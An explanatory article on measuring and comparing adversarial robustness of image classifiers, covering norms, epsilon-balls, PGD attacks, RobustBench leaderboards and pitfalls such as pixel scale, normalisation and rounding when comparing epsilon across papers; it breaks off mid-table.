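# Comparing adversarial robustness across papers at the same epsilon and norm, and the limits of the comparison

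## What robust accuracy at a given epsilon measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Papers usually report robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image by no more than a fixed amount, called epsilon (ε). A value of ε is meaningful only together with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Many papers use the same few norms and values of ε, so readers routinely compare their percentages. Whether that comparison is valid depends first on what the percentage measures.

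Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example of such an alteration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the neural network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the two pictures with the network's labels, which were "panda" at 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" at 99.3% after it. A person can't see any difference between them. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation.

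A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, illustrates how small changes to the input can greatly change the output. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 input values and ε = 0.007, the increase is about 1,054 times m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so if all the weights are equally large, the total typically moves by only about 3 times m. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against an attacker who coordinates the shifts.

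### Norms and the ε-ball

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a second list, holding the amount the attacker adds to each number. A norm reduces that second list to a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a list v and an exponent p:

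‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest absolute change dominates the result, and the infinity-norm equals that change. The 0-norm, which the formula doesn't cover, counts how many values changed, regardless of how much.

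Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and three ways of altering it.

| Change to the four pixels | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B: +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C: +0.08, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For A the 2-norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. A and B are equally large in the infinity-norm, B and C are equally large in the 2-norm, and C is the smallest of the three in the 0-norm and the largest in the infinity-norm. Which change is biggest therefore depends on the norm. For colour images, the 0-norm can be the number of changed pixels or the number of changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed.

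The ε-ball around an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it in the chosen norm. In the infinity-norm the ball is a box, because each value can change by up to ε independently of the others. In the 2-norm it is round, and a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. With ε = 0.05, the infinity-norm ball around the four-pixel image contains A and B but not C. The 2-norm ball with the same ε contains only A, which is exactly on its edge.

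Real images have far more than four values. Most results in this literature come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32×32 pixels, so it has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. An ImageNet image at the common input size of 224×224 pixels has 224×224×3 = 150,528 values. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses this size.

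### What the attacker may do and know

The ball limits how far the attacker may change an image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat that limit as one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that even work with no security purpose needs one, because otherwise nobody can say what result would refute a claim of robustness. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a particular one, but robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a failure.

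An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which means having the model and all its parameters, to various kinds of black-box access, which means lacking the model but perhaps being able to, for instance, send it a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence must not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

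The attacker's access to the network changes robust accuracy considerably. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with an infinity-norm ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack with full access to it. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%.

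### Two equivalent definitions

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy sets a harder condition, one that covers the whole ball:

robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which f(x′) = y for every valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x′) is the label the model returns. If the model mislabels any point in the ball, the image counts as a failure. Since the original image lies in its own ball, an image that the model gets wrong without any perturbation is a failure at every ε, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The definition also assumes that y is the correct label for everything in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, relies on established values of ε that researchers chose with this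 assumption in mind.

Robust accuracy is therefore a worst-case measure, and random testing is a poor guide to it because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

One can reach the same percentage by another road. For each test image, let the minimal distance d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy in these terms:

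robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

An image x passes if d(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, is greater than ε. Otherwise, that perturbation fits inside the ball and x fails. If the model misclassifies the unperturbed image, d(x) is zero, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy.

Suppose a test set has ten images, with infinity-norm minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 30, in steps of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 90%, because nine distances exceed zero. Robust accuracy is 70% at ε = 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255. The 50% is the share of images with distances above 8, regardless of how far above, so the images at 9 and 30 count the same, as do the failures at 1 and 7. Plotting the share against every ε gives the model's robustness curve, and a published robust accuracy is one point on it. An attack that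 looks for minimal distances can trace the curve with little compute. For example, the method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) returns an estimate for every threshold in a single run.

Some papers instead report the average or median minimal distance, which for these ten images would be 9.3 and 8 steps. Readers can't convert either distance into a robust accuracy, which is a share of images, without the distance for each image.

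### How researchers search the ball

The ball contains too many images to check them all. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the usual infinity-norm setting, each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings even if only whole-number pixel values count, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 images. Exact methods that avoid checking every image can also be too slow. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Researchers therefore use an attack to search for a misclassified image.

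The basic tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, which is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. For the infinity norm, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the test image.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
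3. Project the result back into the ball: if it has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid pixel range to the end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe the projection as a check, after each step, on whether the search has moved out of the box. On the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2, a pixel value that began at 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the search has raised it to 107 and the next step is also an increase, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. The ε limit alone would let a value that began at 3 fall to −5, but pixel values can't be negative, so clipping stops it at 0. The review *Adversarial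 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same clipping for 8-bit images.

For the 2-norm, projection shrinks every pixel's change by the same factor. Change B from the four-pixel example has a 2-norm of 0.08, so with ε = 0.05 projection would multiply each pixel's change by 0.625, leaving +0.025 at every pixel.

The panda example used a cruder method, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. It works well only if the gradient at the original image is a good indication of how the loss changes across the rest of the ball.

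Attacks are also used to train more robust models. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly runs an attack on a batch of training images against the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem: find the parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to cut one network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large ε, networks trained on one-step examples had no robustness against PGD. Training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per iteration, according to Bartoldson,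 Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

If an attack finds a misclassified image inside the ε-ball around a test image, the model is vulnerable there. If the attack finds none, the model may be robust at that test image, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. An attack can only overestimate the distance from a test image to the nearest misclassified image, so it can only overestimate the share of test images for which this distance exceeds ε. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at or above the true value, at least for the test images the researchers used.

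Measured robust accuracy can be well above the true value, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At ε = 8, with full access to the model, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network, norm and ε were the same in all three tests, so the true robust accuracy was also the same, and it was no higher than 45.8%. The one-step attack alone would have overstated it by at least ten points.

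Later attacks have also lowered published figures, usually by less. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues with a claimed robust accuracy of 62.5% at 8/255 and 59.5% in the best later evaluation. Another model's figure fell only from 44.7% to 44.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that robust accuracy differs by about one percentage point between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks.

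Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed perturbation causes an error. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while the measured figure is an upper bound. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures off their leaderboard because they often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification. Most comparisons therefore set one upper bound against another, and the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference in true robust accuracy. If measured accuracy is 60% for model A and 57% for model B, the true figures could still be 52% and 56%.

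## Why the same norm and epsilon make results comparable

A model's true robust accuracy depends on the model, the labelled test images, and the set of changes an attacker may make to each image. It does not depend on which attack a researcher runs. If two teams use the same test images, norm and ε, they are estimating the same property of two different models. A reader can then compare their percentages much as they would compare clean accuracy on a shared test set.

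Comparing results at different ε can be badly misleading. The model in the ten-image example had a robust accuracy of 70% at 4/255 and 50% at 8/255. If one team published the 70% and another the 50%, a reader who ignored ε would conclude that the first team's model was 20 points more robust, even though both teams had tested the same model. The gap can be just as large with real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured a robust accuracy of 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255.

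Attacks on a published defence also have to respect its norm and ε. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's developers claim robustness to 2-norm perturbations of up to 1.5, anyone who wants to break it has to find adversarial examples within that limit. Examples that are small in the infinity-norm may be well worth publishing, since they suggest the defence is of limited practical use, but they do not disprove the developers' claim.

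### The standard values and where they came from

Researchers who work with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly choose from a short list of norm and epsilon settings. The last two columns of the table show the most an attacker can change a single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each value changes if the attacker spreads the whole budget evenly.

| Dataset and norm | Usual ε | Largest change to one value | Change to every value if spread evenly |
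|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 1-norm | 12 | 1 (the whole range) | 1.0/255 |
| ImageNet, infinity-norm | 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, 2-norm | 3.0 | 1 (the whole range) | 2.0/255 |
| ImageNet, 1-norm | 40 | 1 (the whole range) | 0.07/255 |

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses the two infinity-norm values and the CIFAR-10 2-norm value. It has no rankings for the other three settings, which are looser conventions.

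The values spread largely because researchers copied earlier papers. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and their network is the oldest entry on the leaderboard for that setting. Croce and colleagues note that it became common practice to test new infinity-norm attacks on the public models of Mądry's group and one other team, which gave later researchers a practical reason to keep using 8/255. The oldest 2-norm entries at 0.5 date from 2019.

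Risse and colleagues observed that customary epsilon values had emerged for many pairs of norm and dataset, and as far as they knew, nobody had given reasons for them. The assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the epsilon-ball sets only an upper limit on epsilon. If it holds at 8/255, it also holds at 7/255 and 3/255, so it doesn't justify choosing one of these values over the others.

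If everyone uses the same ε, such as 8/255, readers can compare models whether or not that value is a sensible size for a perturbation. A shared value matters because many papers report results at only one ε. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single ε, five at a handful of values, and only five across a wide range. If two single-ε papers had picked different values, they would have had no results at the same ε to compare.

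### What follows when the epsilons differ

Papers with different values of ε are sometimes comparable all the same, provided the norm and the test images match. The ball of radius 4/255 around an image lies entirely inside the ball of radius 8/255. A model that gives the right label everywhere in the larger ball therefore gives it everywhere in the smaller one. Raising ε can turn a success into a failure, but never a failure into a success:

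if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then robust accuracy at ε₁ ≥ robust accuracy at ε₂

Suppose model A has a true robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255, and model B has 55% at 4/255. Then A has at least 60% at 4/255, and B has at most 55% at 8/255, so A is ahead by at least five percentage points at every size from 4/255 to 8/255. Outside that range, we can't tell from these two figures which model is more robust. B might have higher clean accuracy and be ahead at 1/255, or it might have higher robust accuracy at 16/255.

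If A instead has 55% at 8/255 and B has 60% at 4/255, either model may be the more robust at either ε. A's accuracy at 4/255 could be 55% or higher, and B's at 8/255 could be 60% or lower. Most mismatched pairs in the literature are probably like this, because the result at the smaller ε is usually the higher percentage.

Alongside the adversarially trained network, Risse and colleagues tested one whose developers had trained it to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The provably trained network scored higher at both epsilons, with 43% against 32% at 4/255 and 27% against 8% at 8/255. A reader who had only its 27% at 8/255 and the adversarially trained network's 32% at 4/255 could not rank the two, and might well guess that the adversarially trained network was more robust.

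This reasoning assumes true robust accuracies, and using measured values weakens only the part about A. If an attack lowers B's accuracy to 55% at 4/255, B's true robust accuracy is at most 55% at both 4/255 and 8/255. But A's measured 60% may be too high, so the conclusion is certain only if the 60% is a certified accuracy.

Such figures are uncommon, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an example. A small network from 2020 has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and a measured accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Any model that an attack reduces to 30% at 4/255 is less robust than this network at both 4/255 and 8/255, and later attacks cannot reverse that ranking.

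### What follows when the norms differ

A figure in one norm also implies something about another norm, though rarely anything useful. For a perturbation v of an image with n values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖v‖∞

The 2-norm is at least as large as the infinity-norm because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. It is at most √n times as large because none of the n squares in the sum is larger than that one. The infinity-norm ball of radius ε therefore contains the 2-norm ball of radius ε and lies inside the 2-norm ball of radius √n × ε.

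A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. The infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255 contains the 2-norm ball of radius 0.031 and lies inside the 2-norm ball of radius 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A model with a true robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 in the infinity-norm therefore has at least 70% at 0.031 in the 2-norm and at most 70% at 1.74. At radii between those two, including the standard 2-norm value of 0.5, the infinity-norm result doesn't narrow the possible range of robust accuracy, which runs from zero to the model's clean accuracy.

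The two standard CIFAR-10 balls overlap, but neither contains the other. With a 2-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the infinity-norm limit of 8/255. This is always possible because any value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 in at least one direction. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by only 2.3/255. Changing values by 8/255 would use up the 2-norm budget after 254 of them, about 8% of the image. So a model may withstand faint changes across the whole image but fail when a few pixels change a lot, or the reverse.

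*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the 2-norm setting of 0.5 as a weaker threat than the infinity-norm setting of 8/255. Models trained for the 2-norm setting do score higher on it than models trained for 8/255 score on theirs, and they lose less clean accuracy. These results reflect how well current training methods cope with each setting. Geometrically, neither threat is weaker, because each attacker can make some changes that the other can't.

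The gap is wider on ImageNet because each image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. The infinity-norm ball of radius 4/255 contains a 2-norm ball of radius 0.016, and its farthest points have a 2-norm of 6.09, about twice the usual 2-norm budget of 3.0. That budget is enough to change every value by about 2/255, or to move nine values across the entire range from 0 to 1. Again, neither the infinity-norm ball of radius 4/255 nor the 2-norm ball of radius 3.0 contains the other.

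The 1-norm favours concentrating changes in a few values even more. On CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 12 allows an attack to move twelve values from one end of the range to the other, or every value by about one 8-bit step. On ImageNet, an epsilon of 40 spread evenly moves each value by less than a tenth of a step, which an ordinary 8-bit image cannot record.

The same arithmetic explains why Carlini and colleagues do not count infinity-norm examples against a 2-norm claim. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an infinity-norm of 0.1 can have a 2-norm of up to 5.5, far above a claimed limit of 1.5. Such an example refutes the claim only if its 2-norm is within 1.5.

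### What RobustBench fixes and what it excludes

Even when teams agree on a norm and an ε, each still runs its own tests. RobustBench began because the field had more than 3,000 papers and it was unclear which methods worked and which only appeared to. Two earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, covered only the defences that existed before their deadlines. RobustML, an earlier site, relied on volunteers to submit evaluations, and few did. Carlini criticised another earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case, for using excessively large perturbations, and for testing models under threat models they weren't trained for.

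RobustBench has separate leaderboards for the infinity-norm at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the infinity-norm at 4/255 on ImageNet, and the 2-norm at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Bunzel counted 98, 38, 30 and 20 models on them respectively. The maintainers evaluate the submitted models themselves, using the same norm, ε and standard attack, AutoAttack, for every model on a leaderboard. For ImageNet, they randomly chose 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and published the list so that everyone tests on the same ones. They also fixed the software versions after finding that different versions of the image-processing code could shift a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points.

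Submitters may choose the architecture, extra training data and image resolution. Differences in resolution would complicate comparison in the 2-norm, where spreading a fixed ε evenly over more values leaves a smaller change for each. In the infinity-norm, ε limits each value separately, so Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to every ImageNet model and treat resolution as a design choice. They mark the entries that used extra data, which gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

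The maintainers exclude three kinds of model, in each case because standard attacks may fail on them without the model being any more robust:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs to a few levels, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow;
- models that use randomness when they classify;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, which makes gradients very expensive or very difficult to compute.

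A random model may label the same image "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next, so whether it labels every image in the ball correctly has no single answer. Croce and colleagues point out that even the definition of robust accuracy is different for such models. Their percentages would therefore not belong in the same column as those of deterministic models, however good the attack.

These rules exclude some serious work along with the defences that merely confuse attacks. Randomness, for example, can help to produce provable guarantees. A model's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research in the excluded directions, and they intend to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test. On the whole the rules seem reasonable, since a ranking that mixed reliable and unreliable figures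 would be of little use.

### The case for norm-bounded robustness

Real attackers are not limited to changes within an infinity-norm bound. They might put a sticker on a road sign, rotate a picture or change its colours. Both groups of authors concede this, and defend norm-bounded tests mainly as a minimum. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. They also value the precision of the setting, which makes robustness something one could in principle compute. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

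Some applications come close to the formal setting. An attacker who can submit an image file directly, as with an ad blocker or a copyright filter, can realistically change pixel values at will. Croce and colleagues also list uses unrelated to security. For example, robust models can be better starting points for training on a new task, and their decisions can be easier to interpret.

Still, progress on the standard setting does not necessarily carry over to other kinds of change. In the project's documentation, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model, which has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. This doesn't contradict the claim that norm-bounded robustness is necessary against attackers, because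 fog is not an adversary. Adversarial training also does help when results are averaged over many types of corruption. But leaderboard rank would have been a poor guide for a buyer choosing among these models for use in fog.

### The leading entries

As of July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, according to Bunzel. The 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 infinity-norm board with 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. Because both were tested with the same norm, ε and standard attack, the difference of almost 30 points fairly measures the field's progress at that setting.

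Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software, reproduces RobustBench's tables for CIFAR-10 in the 2-norm and for ImageNet. A 2023 model by Wang and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 table, with 84.97% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. On ImageNet at 4/255, MIMIR, from a December 2023 paper, has 59.68%, just ahead of a February 2023 model with 59.56%. Wang and colleagues also lead RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, with 42.66% at 8/255. That table uses the same norm and ε as the CIFAR-10 infinity-norm table, but telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling ten apart, so the gap between 42.66% on CIFAR-100 and 73.71% on CIFAR-10 doesn't show which model is more robust.

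Some published rankings put a different model first. MeanSparse, from June 2024, is an addition to a trained network. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' model raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the addition reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. RobustBench lists both numbers and ranks by the lower one. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust model on all four leaderboards.

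The boards also omit some of the strongest results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an infinity-norm robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The paper calls this a record, which makes sense only if the figure is for an epsilon of 4/255, the value used for earlier records.

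## Checking that two papers mean the same epsilon

Two papers can both state an ε of 8/255 and still let the attacker change the image by different amounts. Before comparing their figures, a reader should check the pixel scale, normalisation, rounding, type of 2-norm, clipping, resizing and training ε, in that order. Some mistakes change robust accuracy by half a percentage point and others by more than twenty.

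### Pixel scale

An ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is the same limit as 8/255, or 0.031373, on the 0-to-1 scale. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists each ε both as a fraction and as a decimal, so the scale is clear. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives ε relative to a pixel scale of 256. Dividing 8 by 256 instead of 255 gives 7.97/255, a small enough difference to ignore.

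Readers are unlikely to miss a factor of 255, but a factor of two is easier to overlook. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so an ε of 8/255 on that scale is only 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Similarly, the panda example's ε of 0.007 was one 8-bit step on GoogLeNet's scale, whereas one step on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.0039.

Units sometimes change within a paper. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compress a training set into a few synthetic images per class and attack networks trained on those images. Most of their tables give ε as a fraction such as 2/255, but the main AutoAttack table lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. Their headline CIFAR-10 results are for 2/255, not the usual 8/255. With 50 synthetic images per class, their method has 27.04% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 2.58% at 8/255. A reader who took the first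 figure to be for 8/255 would overstate the method's robust accuracy at that ε about tenfold.

### Normalisation

Many networks subtract an average from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation, separately for red, green and blue. If the attack adds its perturbation after that division, the change in the original pixels is ε times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of about 0.25, an ε of 8/255 becomes about 2/255. SecML's software tutorial *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* uses standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the real limits would be 1.83/255, 1.79/255 and 1.80/255. For Li and colleagues' network, the same mistake would raise the measured robust accuracy from 2.58% to something like 27%.

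There are two ways to define ε on raw pixels when a network takes standardised inputs. One is to convert ε to the standardised scale, as *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of financial images, does. For ImageNet's red channel, which has a standard deviation of 0.229, 8/255 becomes 8/255 ÷ 0.229, or 0.137. The other is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, as SecML does, so that the attack handles only raw pixels. Users of the attack library torchattacks need the second method because the library expects images on the 0-to-1 scale.

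### Rounding

Some researchers round 8/255 to 0.031 (7.905/255) or 0.03 (7.65/255). Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks at 0.031, which they call the default and describe as approximately 8/255. The rounding made no practical difference there, because every network scored zero or very close to it.

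*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lists 25 CIFAR-10 models under ε = 8/255 and three more under a separate heading for 0.031. RobustBench ranks both groups together, with a few exceptions to the rule of one ε per leaderboard. Footnotes on seven of the 99 rows in its CIFAR-10 infinity-norm table, and on a CIFAR-100 entry, say that those models use 0.031 instead of 8/255. The seven include all three models from Croce and Hein's separate group, with identical AutoAttack figures, which suggests that the leaderboard carried over the results at 0.031.

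Rounding matters more if the researchers save the altered images as 8-bit files, because each value can then change only by whole steps. Limits of 7.905 and 7.65 steps both allow a change of at most 7, a full step less than 8/255 allows. Code that rounds to the nearest whole number would instead turn a change of 7.9 into 8, slightly over the stated limit. Evaluations that pass decimal values straight to the model avoid this problem, but they can count attacks that an ordinary image file couldn't store. Torp and colleagues also tested an ε of 0.0025, which is 0.64 of a step and so smaller than any change an 8-bit file can store. Attacks within that limit cut the accuracy of one undefended network from 95.8% to 12.2%.

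### 2-norm totals and averages

The usual 2-norm ε is a total for the whole image. A paper may instead report the root-mean-square change per value, which is the total divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, a total of 0.5 becomes 0.5 ÷ 55.4, or about 0.0090. Mistaking that average for a total would make the attacker seem 55 times weaker than it is. For ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, a total of 3.0 becomes 0.0077, which is close to the CIFAR-10 average even though the total is six times as large.

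The pixel scale matters here too, since a 2-norm of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* reports its ε limits and the mean size of the perturbations its attacks produced on 1,000 images. The mean can't replace ε, because it is lower if some perturbations stop short of the limit. The paper also labels both an infinity-norm ε of 8/255 and a 2-norm ε of 0.5 "medium", although these limits are not equivalent.

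### Clipping to valid pixel values

Robust accuracy covers only valid images. An attack that doesn't clip pixels to the valid range can also use invalid images, which makes its task easier, so the model's true robust accuracy against it is the same as or lower than on valid images alone.

Clipping can also weaken an attack. Some noise attacks draw a random perturbation, scale it to size ε, add it to the image and then clip. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that clipping generally shrinks the perturbation, so the attack doesn't use its full budget. If clipping removes half of the squared 2-norm, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.35. The paper's algorithm chooses the scale so that the perturbation has size ε after clipping.

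Normalised images need converted clipping limits as well as a converted ε. ImageNet's red channel has an average of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so its valid range after normalisation is −2.12 to 2.25. Code that clipped normalised red values to between 0 and 1 would raise every original value below 0.485 to 0.485 and lower every value above 0.714 to 0.714, and these changes can be many times larger than 8/255.

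### Resizing and cropping

ImageNet photographs vary in size, and most models resize and crop them first. A researcher can add the perturbation before or after that step. Suppose a model shrinks a 448×448 image to 224×224 by averaging each block of four pixels. The smallest change, measured by the 2-norm, that shifts one averaged value by c is to shift all four original pixels by c, which has a 2-norm of 2c. A 2-norm budget of 3.0 on the large image is therefore equivalent to 1.5 on the small one. The infinity-norm limit is the same for both images, since shifting all four pixels by 4/255 shifts their average by 4/255.

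Enlarging the image affects the comparison in both norms. If a model enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224, an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image has 49 times as many values to set and can produce patterns that no change to the small image would create. Cropping alone doesn't affect the comparison, because an attacker gains nothing by changing pixels that will be discarded.

Croce and colleagues concede that differences in resizing and cropping make attacks on ImageNet models "not fully comparable". Correcting a published figure for this requires rerunning the attack, so close rankings on ImageNet warrant some extra caution.

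### Training and testing ε

Adversarial training also uses an ε, and a paper may state it more prominently than the ε used for testing. Only the testing ε should be listed with a robust accuracy. Models trained at different ε values can still be compared at the same testing ε, but the comparison may be unfair to a training method if its model was trained at 4/255 and tested at 8/255.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) discusses the worry that a model trained at a single ε may have a "robustness cliff", a sharp loss of robustness just above that ε. The paper recommends training over a range of ε values. During training, the attack starts at a small ε and multiplies it by a constant factor until it finds an adversarial example or reaches a maximum. A model trained this way has no single training ε to compare with another paper's.

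The training epsilon also affects clean accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), robust models trained at 8/255 were slightly but consistently less accurate on unaltered images than those trained at 4/255.

### What a small mismatch costs

The small adversarially trained network that Risse and colleagues attacked lost 24 points of robust accuracy between 4/255 and 8/255, or 6 points per step of 1/255. If accuracy falls evenly across that interval, testing at 0.031 instead of 8/255 raises robust accuracy by about 0.6 points, and testing at 0.03 raises it by about 2.

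That slope comes from one small network, and other networks have different slopes. Croce and Hein tested three versions of JEM, a classifier that uses randomness, at both values. Robust accuracy fell by 36 to 38 points, for example from 47.97% to 9.92%. The table compares the two slopes, using the steepest of the three JEM results.

| ε as written | In steps of 1/255 | Whole 8-bit steps allowed | Points gained over 8/255, small network | Points gained over 8/255, JEM |
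|---|---|---|---|---|
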